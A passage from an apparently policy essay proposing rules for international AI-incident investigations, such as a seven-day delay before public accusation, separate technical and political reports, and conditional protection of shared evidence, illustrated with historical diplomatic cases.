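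**A delay before public accusation** would give investigators time to find an innocent explanation before leaders commit themselves to an accusation. In July OpenAI identified its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. A seven-day delay would have covered that period. It would also leave two days to study the first evidence if that arrived by the five-day deadline suggested earlier. In the Belgrade case, China made its accusation within hours, so its leaders would have had to back down publicly if investigators had then found that the accusation was wrong.

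The delay could bind governments but not newspapers, security companies or the victim, who may have a duty to warn customers. A government could leak its accusation through any of them. It could also use the week to prepare its case instead of reading the evidence. The rule should therefore allow either side to announce the incident and describe the damage, but ask both not to say who was responsible.

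Separate technical and political reports would stop diplomats from adjusting the evidence to suit a settlement, as appears to have happened in the negotiations over the WHO-China study. Investigators could publish a technical report on a fixed date, and governments could then publish their own views on responsibility. In the Belgrade explanation, the same envoy described the targeting errors, conveyed regret and tried to repair relations, so a Chinese official could not accept his account of the map without seeming to accept the rest of his message.

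A government can still pressure its investigators, delay publication or produce a political report that contradicts the technical one. Publishing the technical report lets foreign governments and outside experts see the contradiction, which may do the government some harm. Leaders who have decided to retaliate, or to do nothing, can still ignore the technical findings. None of these safeguards removes that risk, and it may be the hardest to reduce, because an agreement can require a state to produce a log but cannot make its leaders accept what the log shows.

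### Whom the separation protects

Critics could object that these rules would help a guilty state. It could order an attack, go a week without an official accusation, and then release evidence that its rival would be barred from using for sanctions. The rival might also hesitate to respond firmly because it wanted to keep the channel open. Kan describes a similar argument in Washington over military contacts with China, where some people feared that American officials gave Beijing leverage by valuing the contacts too highly.

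In the spring of 1980 the United States was restricting grain sales to the Soviet Union and organising a boycott of the Moscow Olympics over the invasion of Afghanistan, yet it still sent a naval delegation to Moscow for a technical meeting. This suggests that a state can keep up technical contact with a rival without overlooking the rival's wider conduct. An AI protocol should state clearly that a government may still defend its networks immediately, expel suspected spies and impose sanctions on the basis of evidence it gathered itself.

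The ban on using shared evidence would also hurt victims less than it first appears to. Without it, a guilty state would probably withhold the damaging log, so the victim would have nothing to use in court anyway. The ban is harder to defend when an innocent-looking log turns out to contain the only proof of an attack. The victim could publish that finding under the rules of the joint report but could not base sanctions on it. Some governments would consider that too great a sacrifice, and their objection would have some merit if the attacks continued.

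Negotiators could limit the problem by making the protection depend on cooperation, so that a guilty government could keep it only by handing over records that might expose it. The seven-day delay would end early if the responding state failed to freeze its records or missed the deadline for its hashes, and it would never prevent a response to an attack still under way. The ban would protect evidence only if the state had supplied it on time and investigators had found no sign that the state had falsified it.
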